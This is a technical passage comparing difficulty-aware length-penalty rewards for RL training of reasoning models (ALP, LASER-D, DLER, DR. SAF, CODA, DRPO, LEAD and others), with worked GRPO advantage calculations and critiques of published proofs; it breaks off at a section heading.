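The simplest way to use the solve rate is to multiply an ordinary length penalty by it. In their Adaptive Length Penalty, or ALP, Xiang and colleagues do this with a price per token:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \beta\,\frac{\ell}{N}\,\max\!\left(\hat p, \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

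The equation as they print it differs slightly, because it uses $N$ both for the length of the answer and for a normalising constant such as the maximum length. Their text describes a cost per token "scaled by 1/N", so the intended meaning is the one above, with $\ell$ for the length and $N$ for the constant. (The abstract and the method section also describe the penalty as scaling inversely with the solve rate, but the formula makes it rise with the solve rate, in line with the stated aim of penalising easy problems more.)

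The penalty per token is therefore $\beta/N$ times the solve rate. The term $1/K$ sets a minimum, so tokens are still penalized on a problem the model never solves. With 16 rollouts, a problem with no correct answers has the same penalty per token as one with a single correct answer, which is a sixteenth of the penalty on a problem the model always solves. The penalty applies to both correct and wrong answers.

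Xiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to $10^{-7}$. Even without dividing by $N$, an answer of 16,384 tokens, the most their training allowed, would lose less than 0.002, which is too little for a correct answer to score below a wrong one. The penalty can still influence training because GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which is also tiny when every rollout is correct.

Pardinas and colleagues apply the same idea to the penalty near the length limit. Let $P(\ell)$ be zero up to the start of the buffer zone and fall to −1 at the limit. The reward for Apriel-Reasoner, a 15B model, is

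$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,P(\ell), \qquad \lambda = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer hits the limit unfinished} \\ \hat p^{\,\gamma} & \text{if correct} \\ \lambda_f & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

They set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda_f$ to 1. A correct answer that ends halfway through the buffer zone then loses 0.5 if the model always solves the problem and 0.1 if the solve rate is 0.2. A wrong answer loses 0.5 in either case. The main effect is to reduce the penalty on long correct answers to hard problems. Unlike ALP, this reward has no effect on an answer that ends before the buffer zone, so it can't train a model to solve 2 plus 3 in 40 tokens rather than 900.

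Apriel-Reasoner's training also covered code, logic puzzles, function calling and instruction following. For instruction following, the task reward is the share of requirements that the answer meets, but only a perfect score counts towards the solve rate. A problem where every answer meets nine out of ten requirements is therefore rated as hard as one where every answer meets none.

Other rewards scale the penalty only above a threshold. ASRR, which Wu and colleagues use as a baseline for CODA, compares each answer with the shortest correct one in the group. Leaving out a tiny constant, the reward with their settings is

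$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - 0.5 \times \max\!\left(0, \frac{\hat p - 0.75}{0.25}\right) \times \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\ell - \ell_{\text{shortest}}}{2{,}000},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the shortest loses 0.5 of its reward if all eight rollouts are correct, and 0.25 if seven are. If six or fewer are correct, length doesn't affect the reward.

### Different target lengths

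Instead of changing the price of a token, a reward can change the length at which the penalty starts. DIET does both. It multiplies the strength of the penalty by the solve rate, and it also draws a target length $t$ for each problem from a range that depends on the estimated difficulty $D = 1 - \hat p$:

$$t \sim \text{Uniform}\big(\max(0,\ L_{\max}(D - \delta)),\ L_{\max} D\big)$$

Here $L_{\max}$ sets the scale and $\delta$, for example 0.1, sets the width of the range. The equation gives harder problems longer targets, in line with the paper's stated aim, although the sentence after it in the paper describes those targets as shorter. If $L_{\max}$ is 8,000 and $\delta$ is 0.1, a problem with a solve rate of 0.2 gets a target between 5,600 and 6,400 tokens. A problem the model always solves gets a target of zero, so every token counts as excess and the shortest answer always does best.

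DIET bases the penalty on the excess, $\max(0, \ell - t)$. It standardises the excess and correctness separately, subtracting the group's mean from each and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and then combines the two. The pressure to shorten answers rises and falls in cycles during training, to keep the model from settling too early on very short ones.

DIET calculates its targets with a formula, whereas LASER-D derives them from the lengths of the model's own answers. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a static reward called LASER, which gives correct answers a bonus if they stay within a target length. A correct answer that exceeds the target keeps its ordinary reward, whereas cutting it off at that length would make it count as a failure. Liu, Zhou and colleagues still thought one target for all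 problems was too crude. Before training, over 75% of R1-Distill-1.5B's answers on AIME exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500.

LASER-D therefore sorts problems into three classes by solve rate and gives each class its own target $L_d$:

$$R = C + 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\ell \le L_d\}$$

The correctness reward $C$ is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for one in the wrong format. Problems are classed as easy, medium, or hard by the fraction of rollouts that are correct, with boundaries at one third and two thirds. With 8 rollouts, a problem is easy if at least six are correct, medium if three to five are, and hard if two or fewer are. A problem with a true solve rate of 50% is misclassified about 29% of the time, equally often as easy and as hard.

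To choose the targets, the method samples fresh answers to a monitoring set of, say, 500 training problems about every 20 steps. For each class and each candidate length, it calculates the expected number of complete correct answers:

$$\text{ECR}_d(L) = (\text{share of answers no longer than } L) \times |C_d|$$

where $|C_d|$ is the minimum number of correct answers in the class, which is 6, 3 or 1 with 8 rollouts. To expect one complete correct answer on an easy problem, the target only needs to be long enough for one answer in six. On a medium problem it needs to be long enough for one in three, and on a hard one for all of them. So the formula gives hard problems more room even before any difference in how much the model writes on them. The estimate of difficulty comes free with the training rollouts, but the targets don't. Eight answers to each of 500 problems make 4,000 extra answers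 at every update.

The difficulty-aware version of DLER keeps the hard cut-off and changes only where it falls. Liu and colleagues set the limit to

$$L(\hat p) = \begin{cases} 2{,}000 \text{ tokens} & \text{if } \hat p > 0.5 \\ 4{,}000 \text{ tokens} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They first trained a model with the static cut-off and then continued for 150 steps with this one.

The jump at 0.5 is abrupt. With 16 rollouts per problem, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens gets full reward if seven of the group are correct and nothing if nine are. For a problem the model solves half the time, chance decides which reward the answer gets. If the model always solves a problem but always needs 3,000 tokens, every rollout scores zero, so the problem gives no direct signal to write less. LASER-D avoids this because a correct answer that misses its length target loses only the bonus.

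### Rewards that change sign

Scaled penalties and longer targets make length cheaper on hard problems. DR. SAF and CODA go further and pay for it. DR. SAF's length reward is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} \delta_{\text{comp}} & \text{if } \hat p > 0.9 \text{ and } \ell \le m \\ \delta_{\text{ext}} & \text{if } \hat p < 0.1 \text{ and } \ell > m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the median length of the group's correct answers or, if there are none, the average length of all its answers. Both bonuses are positive and smaller than the reward for a correct answer. The bonus goes to the shorter half of the answers on a mastered problem, and to the longer ones on a problem that the model hardly ever solves. If the model's success rate is between 10% and 90%, length doesn't affect the reward.

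CODA makes the change gradual. It calculates two weights from the solve rate:

$$w_{\text{easy}} = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\hat p - 0.75}{0.25}\right), \qquad w_{\text{hard}} = \max\!\left(0, \frac{0.25 - \hat p}{0.25}\right)$$

The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\,\big(1 + (\beta\,w_{\text{hard}} - \alpha\,w_{\text{easy}})\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the answer's length minus the group's mean length, divided by the standard deviation, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from Arora and Zanette's rule. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.2. If the model gets every rollout right, the formula is the same as Arora and Zanette's with their $\alpha$ at 0.2. As the solve rate falls, the penalty shrinks until it vanishes at 75%, and below 25% a bonus for longer correct answers takes its place.

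The sloping weights reduce the effect of noise but don't remove it. A problem with a true solve rate of exactly 80% should have a $w_{\text{easy}}$ of 0.20, but with 16 rollouts its average weight is about 0.28. The average is higher because the weight keeps rising when a group scores above 80%, but stops falling at 75%, where it reaches zero.

CODA's bonus directly favours a longer correct answer over a shorter one only when two or three of the 16 answers in a group are correct. If none are correct, $w_{\text{hard}}$ is at its maximum, but there is no correct answer to apply it to. If one is correct, the bonus is larger when that answer is longer than the wrong ones, but there is no other correct answer to compare it with. If four or more are correct, the bonus is zero.

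### Two problems under three rewards

The easy and hard problems from the comparison of static rules show how the three designs differ. The model solves the easy one in all ten rollouts and the hard one in two of ten. Suppose ALP's full penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens, which is the same as the fixed penalty in that comparison and far higher than the one Xiang and colleagues used. Suppose also that LASER-D's target is 500 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones.

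| Rollout | Tokens | ALP | LASER-D | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | 400 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Easy, correct | 800 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Hard, correct | 6,000 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Hard, correct | 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| Hard, wrong | 8,000 | −0.08 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under ALP, the penalty per token on the hard problem is a fifth of the penalty on the easy one. This raises the average reward on the hard problem from −0.20 under the fixed penalty to 0.12. Short wrong guesses would get almost zero, so a serious attempt now earns more on average. The shorter of the two correct answers to the hard problem still scores higher, by 0.04. The gap is 0.02 on the easy problem, where the answers differ by 400 tokens instead of 4,000.

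LASER-D's bonus is worth 0.5 on both problems, but the length at which the model loses it differs between them. The reward doesn't favor shorter answers within the target, so a 7,900-token answer to the hard problem would score as well as a 6,000-token one. This cutoff also makes the reward sensitive to where the target falls. With a target of 5,000 tokens, neither correct answer would get the bonus, and with a target of 12,000, both would.

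Of the three, only CODA gives the longer correct answer to the hard problem a higher reward than the shorter one. The difference is only about 0.03, compared with 0.09 in favour of the shorter answer on the easy problem. The hard problem's solve rate is 20%, close to the 25% at which the bonus disappears, and a third correct answer would have removed the bonus.

### Bonuses for long wrong answers

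DR. SAF would treat the easy problem much as CODA does, giving the 400-token answers a bonus. On the hard problem, its length reward would be zero, because a solve rate of 20% is between its two thresholds. The two methods differ on even harder problems. Suppose all ten rollouts are wrong, five with 6,000 tokens and five with 10,000. CODA gives every answer zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. DR. SAF gives $\delta_{\text{ext}}$ to the five longer answers, since they exceed the average of 8,000 tokens.

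DR. SAF deliberately encourages longer incorrect answers. The bonus in its formula doesn't depend on correctness, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a reward for these answers that prompts the model to explore more deeply. This has some appeal because the model otherwise learns nothing from a problem with no correct rollouts, and a longer attempt might eventually find a solution. LASER-DE, a variant of LASER-D, also encourages longer reasoning in wrong answers.

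Wu and colleagues tested the idea on CODA. They trained a version that gave the length bonus on hard problems to wrong answers as well as correct ones, and tracked its performance on AIME 2025 during training, sampling 32 answers per problem. The answers grew substantially longer, but accuracy didn't improve.

This result is unsurprising given the formula. When every rollout is wrong, $w_{\text{hard}}$ is 1, so the bonus is strongest in groups where no correct answer competes with it. Length is also measured relative to the group, so the longest answers get the largest bonus however long answers become, and only the maximum answer length stops the growth. DR. SAF's threshold is the group's average, so it also rises as answers get longer.

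The test covered one 8B model and one benchmark of 30 problems, and DR. SAF's bonus may do less damage because it applies only below a solve rate of 10%. The models that Chen and colleagues trained wrote shorter answers after training, even on AIME. When the researchers replaced their length reward with a simple length penalty, average accuracy fell by almost eight points. But that change removed the bonus for short answers to mastered problems as well as the one for long wrong answers, and it made the model's answers shorter overall, so the drop doesn't show that rewarding long wrong answers helped. The CODA experiment isolates the bonus for long wrong answers, and its result suggests rewarding extra length only when the answer is correct.

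## How comparing answers within a group changes a length reward

The tables so far compared raw rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages, which it computes by subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This normalization can give a correct answer a negative advantage, and it can make a length penalty affect training as strongly as one sixteen times its size.

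### Correct answers with negative advantages

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six rollouts, three correct and three wrong. It applies Arora and Zanette's rule, which compares the lengths of correct answers. The correct answers have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and get rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong ones get 0. The mean reward is about 0.25, so the longest correct answer gets a below-average reward. Its advantage is −0.17, so training makes it less likely.

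The table shows the advantages without a length reward and at two strengths of the rule. The rewards in the example correspond to $\alpha$ = 1.

| Rollout | Tokens | No length reward | $\alpha$ = 1 | $\alpha$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | +1.00 | +1.58 | +1.09 |
| Correct | 2,500 | +1.00 | +1.14 | +1.04 |
| Correct | 4,000 | +1.00 | −0.17 | +0.86 |
| Wrong (three) | 2,800 to 3,800 | −1.00 | −0.85 | −1.00 |

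Li and colleagues call this the root cause of the accuracy that earlier methods lost. But the example uses $\alpha$ = 1, the strongest penalty the rule allows, while Arora and Zanette reported results for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. In this group, the long correct answer gets a negative advantage only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.9. At $\alpha$ = 0.2, a correct answer this far above the average length gets a negative advantage only if the solve rate is above about 93%, or at least 15 correct rollouts out of 16. Discouraging one long answer there probably does little harm, since the model has plenty of shorter correct ones. This effect is therefore a real risk under strong penalties, but it can't explain every loss of accuracy under weak ones.

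### When every answer is right, or every answer is wrong

A different problem arises in groups where all the rollouts are correct. Suppose each token costs $\lambda$, so that a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens gets $1 - \lambda\ell$. The mean reward is then $1 - \lambda\,\text{mean}(\ell)$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\,\text{std}(\ell)$, so the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(1 - \lambda \ell_i) - (1 - \lambda\,\text{mean}(\ell))}{\lambda\,\text{std}(\ell)} = -\frac{\ell_i - \text{mean}(\ell)}{\text{std}(\ell)}$$

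When all the rollouts are correct, the penalty per token cancels out, so doubling it or dividing it by a hundred makes no difference, as long as it isn't zero. If all the rollouts are wrong, the rewards lose the 1 for a correct answer, but the result is the same. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out this cancellation in *LEAD* and conclude that length then drives training at full strength, whatever penalty the developer chose.

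Groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong are common. He et al. sampled 64 answers from Qwen3-4B to each MATH500 problem. The model got 309 of the 500 problems right every time and 26 wrong every time, which together make up two thirds of the problems. Smaller groups are more likely to be all correct or all wrong. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 44% chance of containing no correct answer.

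The cancellation undermines ALP, whose penalty per token rises with the solve rate. If none of 16 rollouts is correct, ALP applies its smallest penalty per token, a sixteenth of the full one. But it applies the same penalty per token to all 16 rollouts, so the reduction cancels. If half of the wrong answers have 6,000 tokens and half have 10,000, the shorter ones get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, as they would under a static penalty.

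The discount does have an effect in mixed groups. The next table shows how much an extra 1,000 tokens lowers an answer's advantage compared with an equally correct answer. The values are calculated for a full penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens and for answer lengths that have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens and are unrelated to correctness.

| Correct out of 16 | Static price | ALP |
|---|---|---|
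| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under ALP, the pressure to shorten answers is about forty times weaker when one answer in the group is correct than when none is. The pressure from a static length penalty also varies with difficulty. It is strongest on the easiest and hardest problems and weakest on those with a solve rate near one half.

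With ALP's actual full penalty of $10^{-7}$ per token, the pressure to write less is only 0.0001 in a group with eight correct answers, but it is still 0.50 in groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Nearly all the pressure would therefore come from problems that the model always or never solves, and the solve rate would hardly matter for the rest.

This analysis follows from the formulas for ALP and GRPO, not from measurements of a training run, and it depends on implementation details. GRPO implementations usually add a small constant, $\epsilon$, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a length-penalty coefficient of $10^{-7}$ and 16 wrong answers, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.0000125. If $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, the advantages shrink by only 7%, but if it is $10^{-4}$, they shrink by almost 90%, which preserves part of ALP's reduction of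 the length penalty on hard problems.

The cancellation also fails if the algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. DLER, for example, divides by the spread of rewards over the whole batch, which preserves the relative size of the penalties on different problems. Discarding uniform groups, as DLER also does, eliminates the issue, but then problems that the model always solves put no pressure on it to write less. A reward can also ignore the length of wrong answers, as CODA's does, so that an all-wrong group gives no push in either direction.

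Dividing by the standard deviation removes a coefficient's size but keeps its sign, so DR. SAF's bonus for long answers to unsolved problems still favours length, perhaps more strongly than the bonus's size suggests. An all-wrong group has no correct answer to outweigh the bonus. Leaving aside the reward for self-assessment, if the lengths in such a group divide evenly around the average, the longer half gets +1 and the shorter half −1, however small the bonus is.

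### Length penalties on wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports results from training Qwen3-1.7B with various length rewards for 1,200 steps, using groups of 16 answers. Training collapsed with all eight rewards that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers, but with only one of the six others. One of the eight penalized every answer by 0.3 times its length divided by the 8,192-token limit. With that reward, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.8% before training to 68.0%, and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 561.

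The paper's explanation rests on a proposition about two wrong answers whose rewards depend only on length. The proposition incorrectly concludes that their advantages grow without limit as their lengths converge. Each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the paper's own formula gives advantages of +1 and −1 however small the gap is. The proof treats the difference in length as fixed while the standard deviation approaches zero, but the two shrink together. In a group of $G$ rollouts, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 3.9 for 16 rollouts.

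The formula implies that the pressure to shorten answers doesn't weaken as their lengths get closer. Wrong answers of 600 and 601 tokens get the same advantages as wrong answers of 600 and 6,000. Training favours the shorter one whenever the lengths differ, and this constant push over hundreds of steps could produce a collapse without any explosion.

The paper also varied the weight on wrong answers while keeping a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct ones. Runs with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 all collapsed. That a weight of 0.01 was enough fits the cancellation, but the printed reward has the opposite sign from the one in the proposition. For a wrong answer it is

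$$R = -\beta\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the token limit, so the shortest wrong answers lose the most. If the code matched this formula, the penalty favoured longer wrong answers and can hardly have caused the collapse. The bonus for short correct answers may have caused it instead. The model solved most problems before training, so all-correct groups were probably frequent, and in those groups the bonus pushes at full strength. This would also account for one of the two runs with a weight of zero, which collapsed to 59.6% accuracy. The run with a flat penalty of 0.3 doesn't have the sign problem, and remains the better evidence against penalising the length of wrong answers.

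ACOER, the method that the paper proposes, gives a length bonus only to correct answers. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers. The bonus's strength starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time during training, but shrinks by 5% at a time while accuracy is down more than two points over the last 100 steps. The final model scored 88.4% on MATH500 with 2,134 tokens, compared with 84.4% and 2,255 tokens for the surviving run with a fixed bonus. Each result comes from a single run, though, and the method's outcome varies with the random seed. On the hardest of MATH500's five levels, ACOER scored almost four points below the untrained model. Its adjustable strength also has less influence than it seems to, because it cancels out in every group where all answers are correct, unless it reaches zero.

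A penalty on all answers can even make them longer in the end. He and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH with the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \frac{\ell}{6{,}144}$$

where 6,144 tokens was the maximum length. With Qwen3-4B, average length fell at first and then rose again. Correct answers kept getting shorter, but wrong ones stayed much longer, and more and more responses contained no final answer that the scoring program could read. Among the responses that did contain one, accuracy held steady. The 1.7B model behaved quite differently: its answers collapsed in length after about 35 steps, and accuracy dropped. The 8B model's answers shortened steadily, with only a slight rebound late in the run.

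He and colleagues conjecture that continued pressure to be brief damaged the 4B model's ability to finish a solution and left it producing incoherent text on a growing number of problems. Two features of GRPO may have helped to keep the wrong answers long. If every rollout in a group runs to the limit, all the rewards are equal and the penalty has no effect. The version of GRPO printed in their paper also averages over the tokens of each answer, so an advantage of −1 discourages each token of a 6,000-token answer a tenth as strongly as each token of a 600-token one. No experiment on this run has isolated either effect, and neither explains why the smaller model changed in the opposite direction.

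### A floor under correct answers

DR. SAF deals with negative advantages directly. Its Boundary Preservation Mechanism replaces the group's mean reward $\mu$ with an adjusted baseline, and leaves the standard deviation as it was. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues give is that no correct answer ever gets a negative advantage. Their main text and their appendix define the baseline differently:

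$$\text{main text: } \max\!\big(\mu,\ R_{\min}\big) \qquad \text{appendix: } \min\!\big(\mu,\ R_{\min}\big)$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward of any correct answer in the group. For the guarantee to hold, the baseline must not be higher than $R_{\min}$, and only the minimum ensures that.

In the six rollouts from the DRPO example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the lowest correct reward is 0.20. Using the maximum of the two as the baseline leaves the 4,000-token answer's advantage at −0.17, while using the minimum raises it to exactly 0. At $\alpha$ = 0.2, the maximum would raise the baseline from 0.45 to 0.84 and cut the advantages of the three correct answers from about 1 to between 0 and 0.23. The formula in the main text, which uses the maximum, is therefore almost certainly a misprint.

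When Chen and colleagues removed the floor, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 75.3% to 67.9%, while average length fell from 2,773 tokens to 2,544. Losing seven points of accuracy is a lot for an 8% cut in length, so the floor seems to matter a good deal in their set-up. But it doesn't undo the cancellation. If the model solves a problem every time and half of its answers earn the bonus for brevity, ordinary GRPO gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. With the floor, they get +2 and 0. The gap is still 2, whatever the size of the bonus.

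*SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the same guarantee by adjusting the penalty instead of the baseline. It estimates a best length for each problem from the sampled answers and penalises only correct answers that exceed it. For each group, it then uses the largest penalty coefficient that leaves no correct answer with a negative advantage. If all the answers are correct, that coefficient is zero, so the model is not trained to shorten its answers to problems it has fully mastered.

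This choice penalizes long correct answers severely on hard problems. The earlier hard problem had two correct answers, of 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, and eight wrong ones of 8,000. The formula puts the best length at 6,000 tokens. Without a length reward, both correct answers would get an advantage of +2. With the coefficient as large as the guarantee permits, the shorter one gets almost +3 and the longer one gets exactly 0. One of only two correct answers then contributes nothing to training, even though a difficulty-aware reward should be lenient on hard problems.

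Hu and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-1.5B with a fixed coefficient. The model averaged 57.5% accuracy with 3,644 tokens, compared with 61.9% and 5,169 tokens for the full method, which adjusts the coefficient. Because the token counts differ so much, the two runs don't show which method is better at equal length.

### Comparing lengths separately

Another repair is to calculate one advantage for correctness and another for length, and only then add them. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, do this with a method called DDCA. Each answer's advantage for correctness is its score minus the average score of the other rollouts. For a correct answer, they then subtract

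$$\beta \times \hat p \times \big(s_i - \text{mean of } s \text{ over the other correct answers}\big)$$

where $\hat p$ is the solve rate and $s_i$ is the sigmoid of the answer's length relative to the correct answers, as in Arora and Zanette's rule. Wrong answers have no length term. Nothing divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so the factor $\hat p$ survives even when every answer is correct.

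With $\beta$ = 0.2, the 400-token correct answers to the earlier easy problem get an advantage 0.10 higher than the 800-token ones. On the hard problem the gap is 0.04, two fifths as large, although the solve rate is only a fifth as high. The gap shrinks less than the solve rate because each of the two correct answers is compared only with the other, which exaggerates the difference between them.

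Peng and colleagues motivate DDCA with a problem they call dilution of the length baseline. If only correct answers are penalized for length, wrong answers count as length zero in the group's mean, which makes even a short correct answer look long. On the hard problem, correct answers average 8,000 tokens, but the baseline is only 1,600 because a fifth of the answers are correct. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the 6,000-token answer's advantage before division falls from 0.80 to 0.58, even though it is shorter than the average correct answer.

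In standard GRPO, however, most of this dilution disappears when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The two correct answers have advantages of 2.38 and 1.56, which average 1.97, compared with 2.00 without a penalty. Dilution is mainly a problem for algorithms that skip the division, including the one DDCA builds on.

Their ablation doesn't show the predicted excess pressure to shorten answers either. When they kept the solve-rate factor but compared lengths across the whole group, answers were longer than with full DDCA. The model used 3,973 tokens on MATH500, compared with 3,248, at about the same accuracy. On AIME 2025 it used 11,111 tokens and scored 25.4%, compared with 9,616 tokens and 26.5%. Separating the two comparisons evidently helped to shorten answers, but probably not for the reason given.

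LEAD keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately. It calculates one normalised advantage for correctness and another for length, adds them with weights, and rescales the sum over the whole batch. In an all-correct group, the correctness advantage is zero and the length advantage keeps its weight, so a small weight now has a small effect. With a difficulty-aware reward such as ALP, the solve-rate factor has to be applied after the division. If it stayed inside the length reward, separate normalisation would cancel it in every group, including mixed ones.

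The length reward in LEAD is highest at the average length of the problem's correct answers and decreases for shorter or longer answers. If there are no correct answers, the target becomes the maximum length, so the longest answers earn the highest length reward. Wei and colleagues accept rewarding longer attempts in this case because the weight on length, which adjusts automatically during training, soon falls from near 0.5 and settles at about 0.07.

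They also trained R1-Distill-1.5B with ordinary GRPO at several fixed weightings, which gives a rough test of the cancellation. With correctness and length weighted 4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, the models averaged 1,802, 1,689 and 1,847 tokens, so a fourfold change in the relative weight of length had no consistent effect. But training also had a 4,000-token limit, and judging by its efficiency score, the run without a length reward averaged only about 2,300 tokens, so there wasn't much left to cut.

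There is little evidence that separate normalisation improves accuracy. At fixed weights, LEAD's pipeline beat GRPO at every ratio tested, but it also scored six points higher than GRPO without the length reward, so much of the gain came from other differences in training. GDPO, the earlier method that LEAD takes the idea from, normalises separately with fixed weights. On the 1.5B model, GDPO scored 45.5% with 1,643 tokens, and GRPO scored 48.1% with 1,847. On the 7B model, GDPO scored 59.8% with 2,171 tokens, and GRPO scored 59.3% with 2,482.

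DRPO departs furthest from GRPO and doesn't use its advantages at all. Training raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, and length only affects how the push is divided among the correct answers. Each correct answer gets a weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\ell_i/\kappa C)}{\text{mean of } \exp(-\ell/\kappa C) \text{ over the correct answers}}$$

where $C$ is the maximum length and a smaller $\kappa$ favours short answers more strongly. With $C$ = 8,000 and $\kappa$ = 0.1, the three correct answers in the example get weights of 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. With $\kappa$ = 0.5 they get 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73. The weights are always positive and average 1, so a long correct answer never counts as a mistake. The length of wrong answers plays no part.

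DRPO's length reward is static, since $\kappa$ is the same for every problem, but DRPO did better than the difficulty-aware ALP when Li and colleagues tested both on four mathematics benchmarks. On R1-Distill-7B, DRPO averaged 71.4% with 1,502 tokens and ALP 67.9% with 2,170. On the 1.5B model, DRPO averaged 62.4% with 1,527 tokens and ALP 60.6% with 3,494. The two methods start from different training algorithms, so the lead isn't due to the length reward alone. Still, a static reward can beat a difficulty-aware one when the two methods compare answers differently, so a fair test of difficulty-awareness has to compare answers the same way under both rewards.

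## The argument that difficulty-aware rewards keep more accuracy at equal average length

The usual informal argument for difficulty-aware rewards over static ones is that a model can use fewer tokens on easy problems without losing accuracy, but not on hard ones. Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a proof in an appendix to the DR. SAF paper. They conclude that their reward gives higher expected accuracy than a static length penalty when the models trained with each have the same average response length on a test set.

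Checking supports the basic idea, but the proof omits a condition it needs. With realistic answer lengths, the advantage is also smaller and holds over a narrower range than the conclusion suggests.

### The proof

A share $p$ of the test problems is easy, meaning that the model solves them more than 90% of the time, and the rest are hard. Before training, answers to both kinds average $L_0$ tokens. Accuracy is $A_{\text{high}}$ on the easy problems and $A_{\text{low}}$ on the hard ones, so overall accuracy is

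$$A_0 = p\,A_{\text{high}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{low}}$$

Chen and colleagues then assume that easy answers can shrink to a minimum length $\ell_{\min}$ without losing accuracy, and that hard answers lose accuracy at a constant rate of $\gamma$ per token once they are shorter than a threshold, which the paper calls $\ell_{\max}$. The paper uses a constant rate to keep the algebra simple.

The static reward subtracts the same amount per token on every problem. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that it shortens all answers by a fixed amount, until the average reaches a target $L$. (Strictly, they let hard answers lose at least as many tokens as the average, but the simplest case is an equal cut.) Easy problems keep their accuracy. Hard answers now have $L$ tokens, which is $\ell_{\max} - L$ below the threshold, so overall accuracy is

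$$A_{\text{static}} = A_0 - (1-p)\,\gamma\,(\ell_{\max} - L)$$

The difficulty-aware reward gives a bonus to the shorter half of the correct answers, but only on easy problems, where more than 90% of rollouts are correct. At least 45% of the rollouts on an easy problem therefore earn the bonus, and training makes answers like these more likely on that problem and similar ones. If the solve rate drops to 90% or below, the bonus stops until the rate recovers. Chen and colleagues call this a regret mechanism. Short answers to hard problems earn no bonus, so answers to these problems stay at about $L_0$ tokens and accuracy stays at $A_{\text{low}}$.

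Overall accuracy therefore stays at $A_0$, and the advantage over the static reward is

$$A_{\text{aware}} - A_{\text{static}} = (1-p)\,\gamma\,(\ell_{\max} - L)$$

This is the share of hard problems multiplied by the accuracy that the static reward costs on each.

The proof omits DR. SAF's bonus for longer answers to the hardest problems. If that bonus works as intended, some hard answers grow beyond $L_0$, and easy answers have to shrink further to keep the average the same.

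### A worked example

Suppose 60% of problems are easy, the rest are hard, and every answer starts at 8,000 tokens. Answers to easy problems can shrink to 2,000 tokens without losing accuracy. Answers to hard problems can shrink to 6,000, but each further cut of 1,000 tokens lowers accuracy on those problems by 5 percentage points. The target average is 5,000 tokens.

If every answer shrinks to 5,000 tokens, the hard ones are 1,000 tokens below their threshold and lose 5 points. Hard problems make up 40% of the set, so overall accuracy falls by 2 points. If the hard answers instead stay at 8,000 tokens and the easy ones shrink to 3,000, the average is still 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.4 × 8,000 = 5,000, but accuracy doesn't fall.

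The size of the advantage depends on the target average length. The table compares uniform shortening with the best possible split of tokens between easy and hard problems, assuming that easy answers can't go below 2,000 tokens.

| Average length | Loss if uniform | Best split (easy / hard) | Loss with best split | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 4,667 / 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 3,000 / 8,000 | 0 | 2.0 points |
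| 4,400 | 3.2 points | 2,000 / 8,000 | 0 | 3.2 points |
| 3,600 | 4.8 points | 2,000 / 6,000 | 0 | 4.8 points |
| 3,000 | 6.0 points | 2,000 / 4,500 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 2,000 | 8.0 points | 2,000 / 2,000 | 8.0 points | 0 |

At average lengths of 6,000 tokens or more, uniform shortening loses no accuracy, so a difficulty-aware reward has no advantage. It can leave hard answers untouched only until the average falls to 4,400 tokens, where easy answers reach their minimum length. Lower averages require shortening hard answers too, which loses no accuracy until hard answers reach 6,000 tokens, at an overall average of 3,600. Below that average, every split of tokens between easy and hard answers loses accuracy. The advantage of difficulty-aware rewards is largest at 3,600 and shrinks below it, because fewer tokens remain to redistribute.

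### The missing condition

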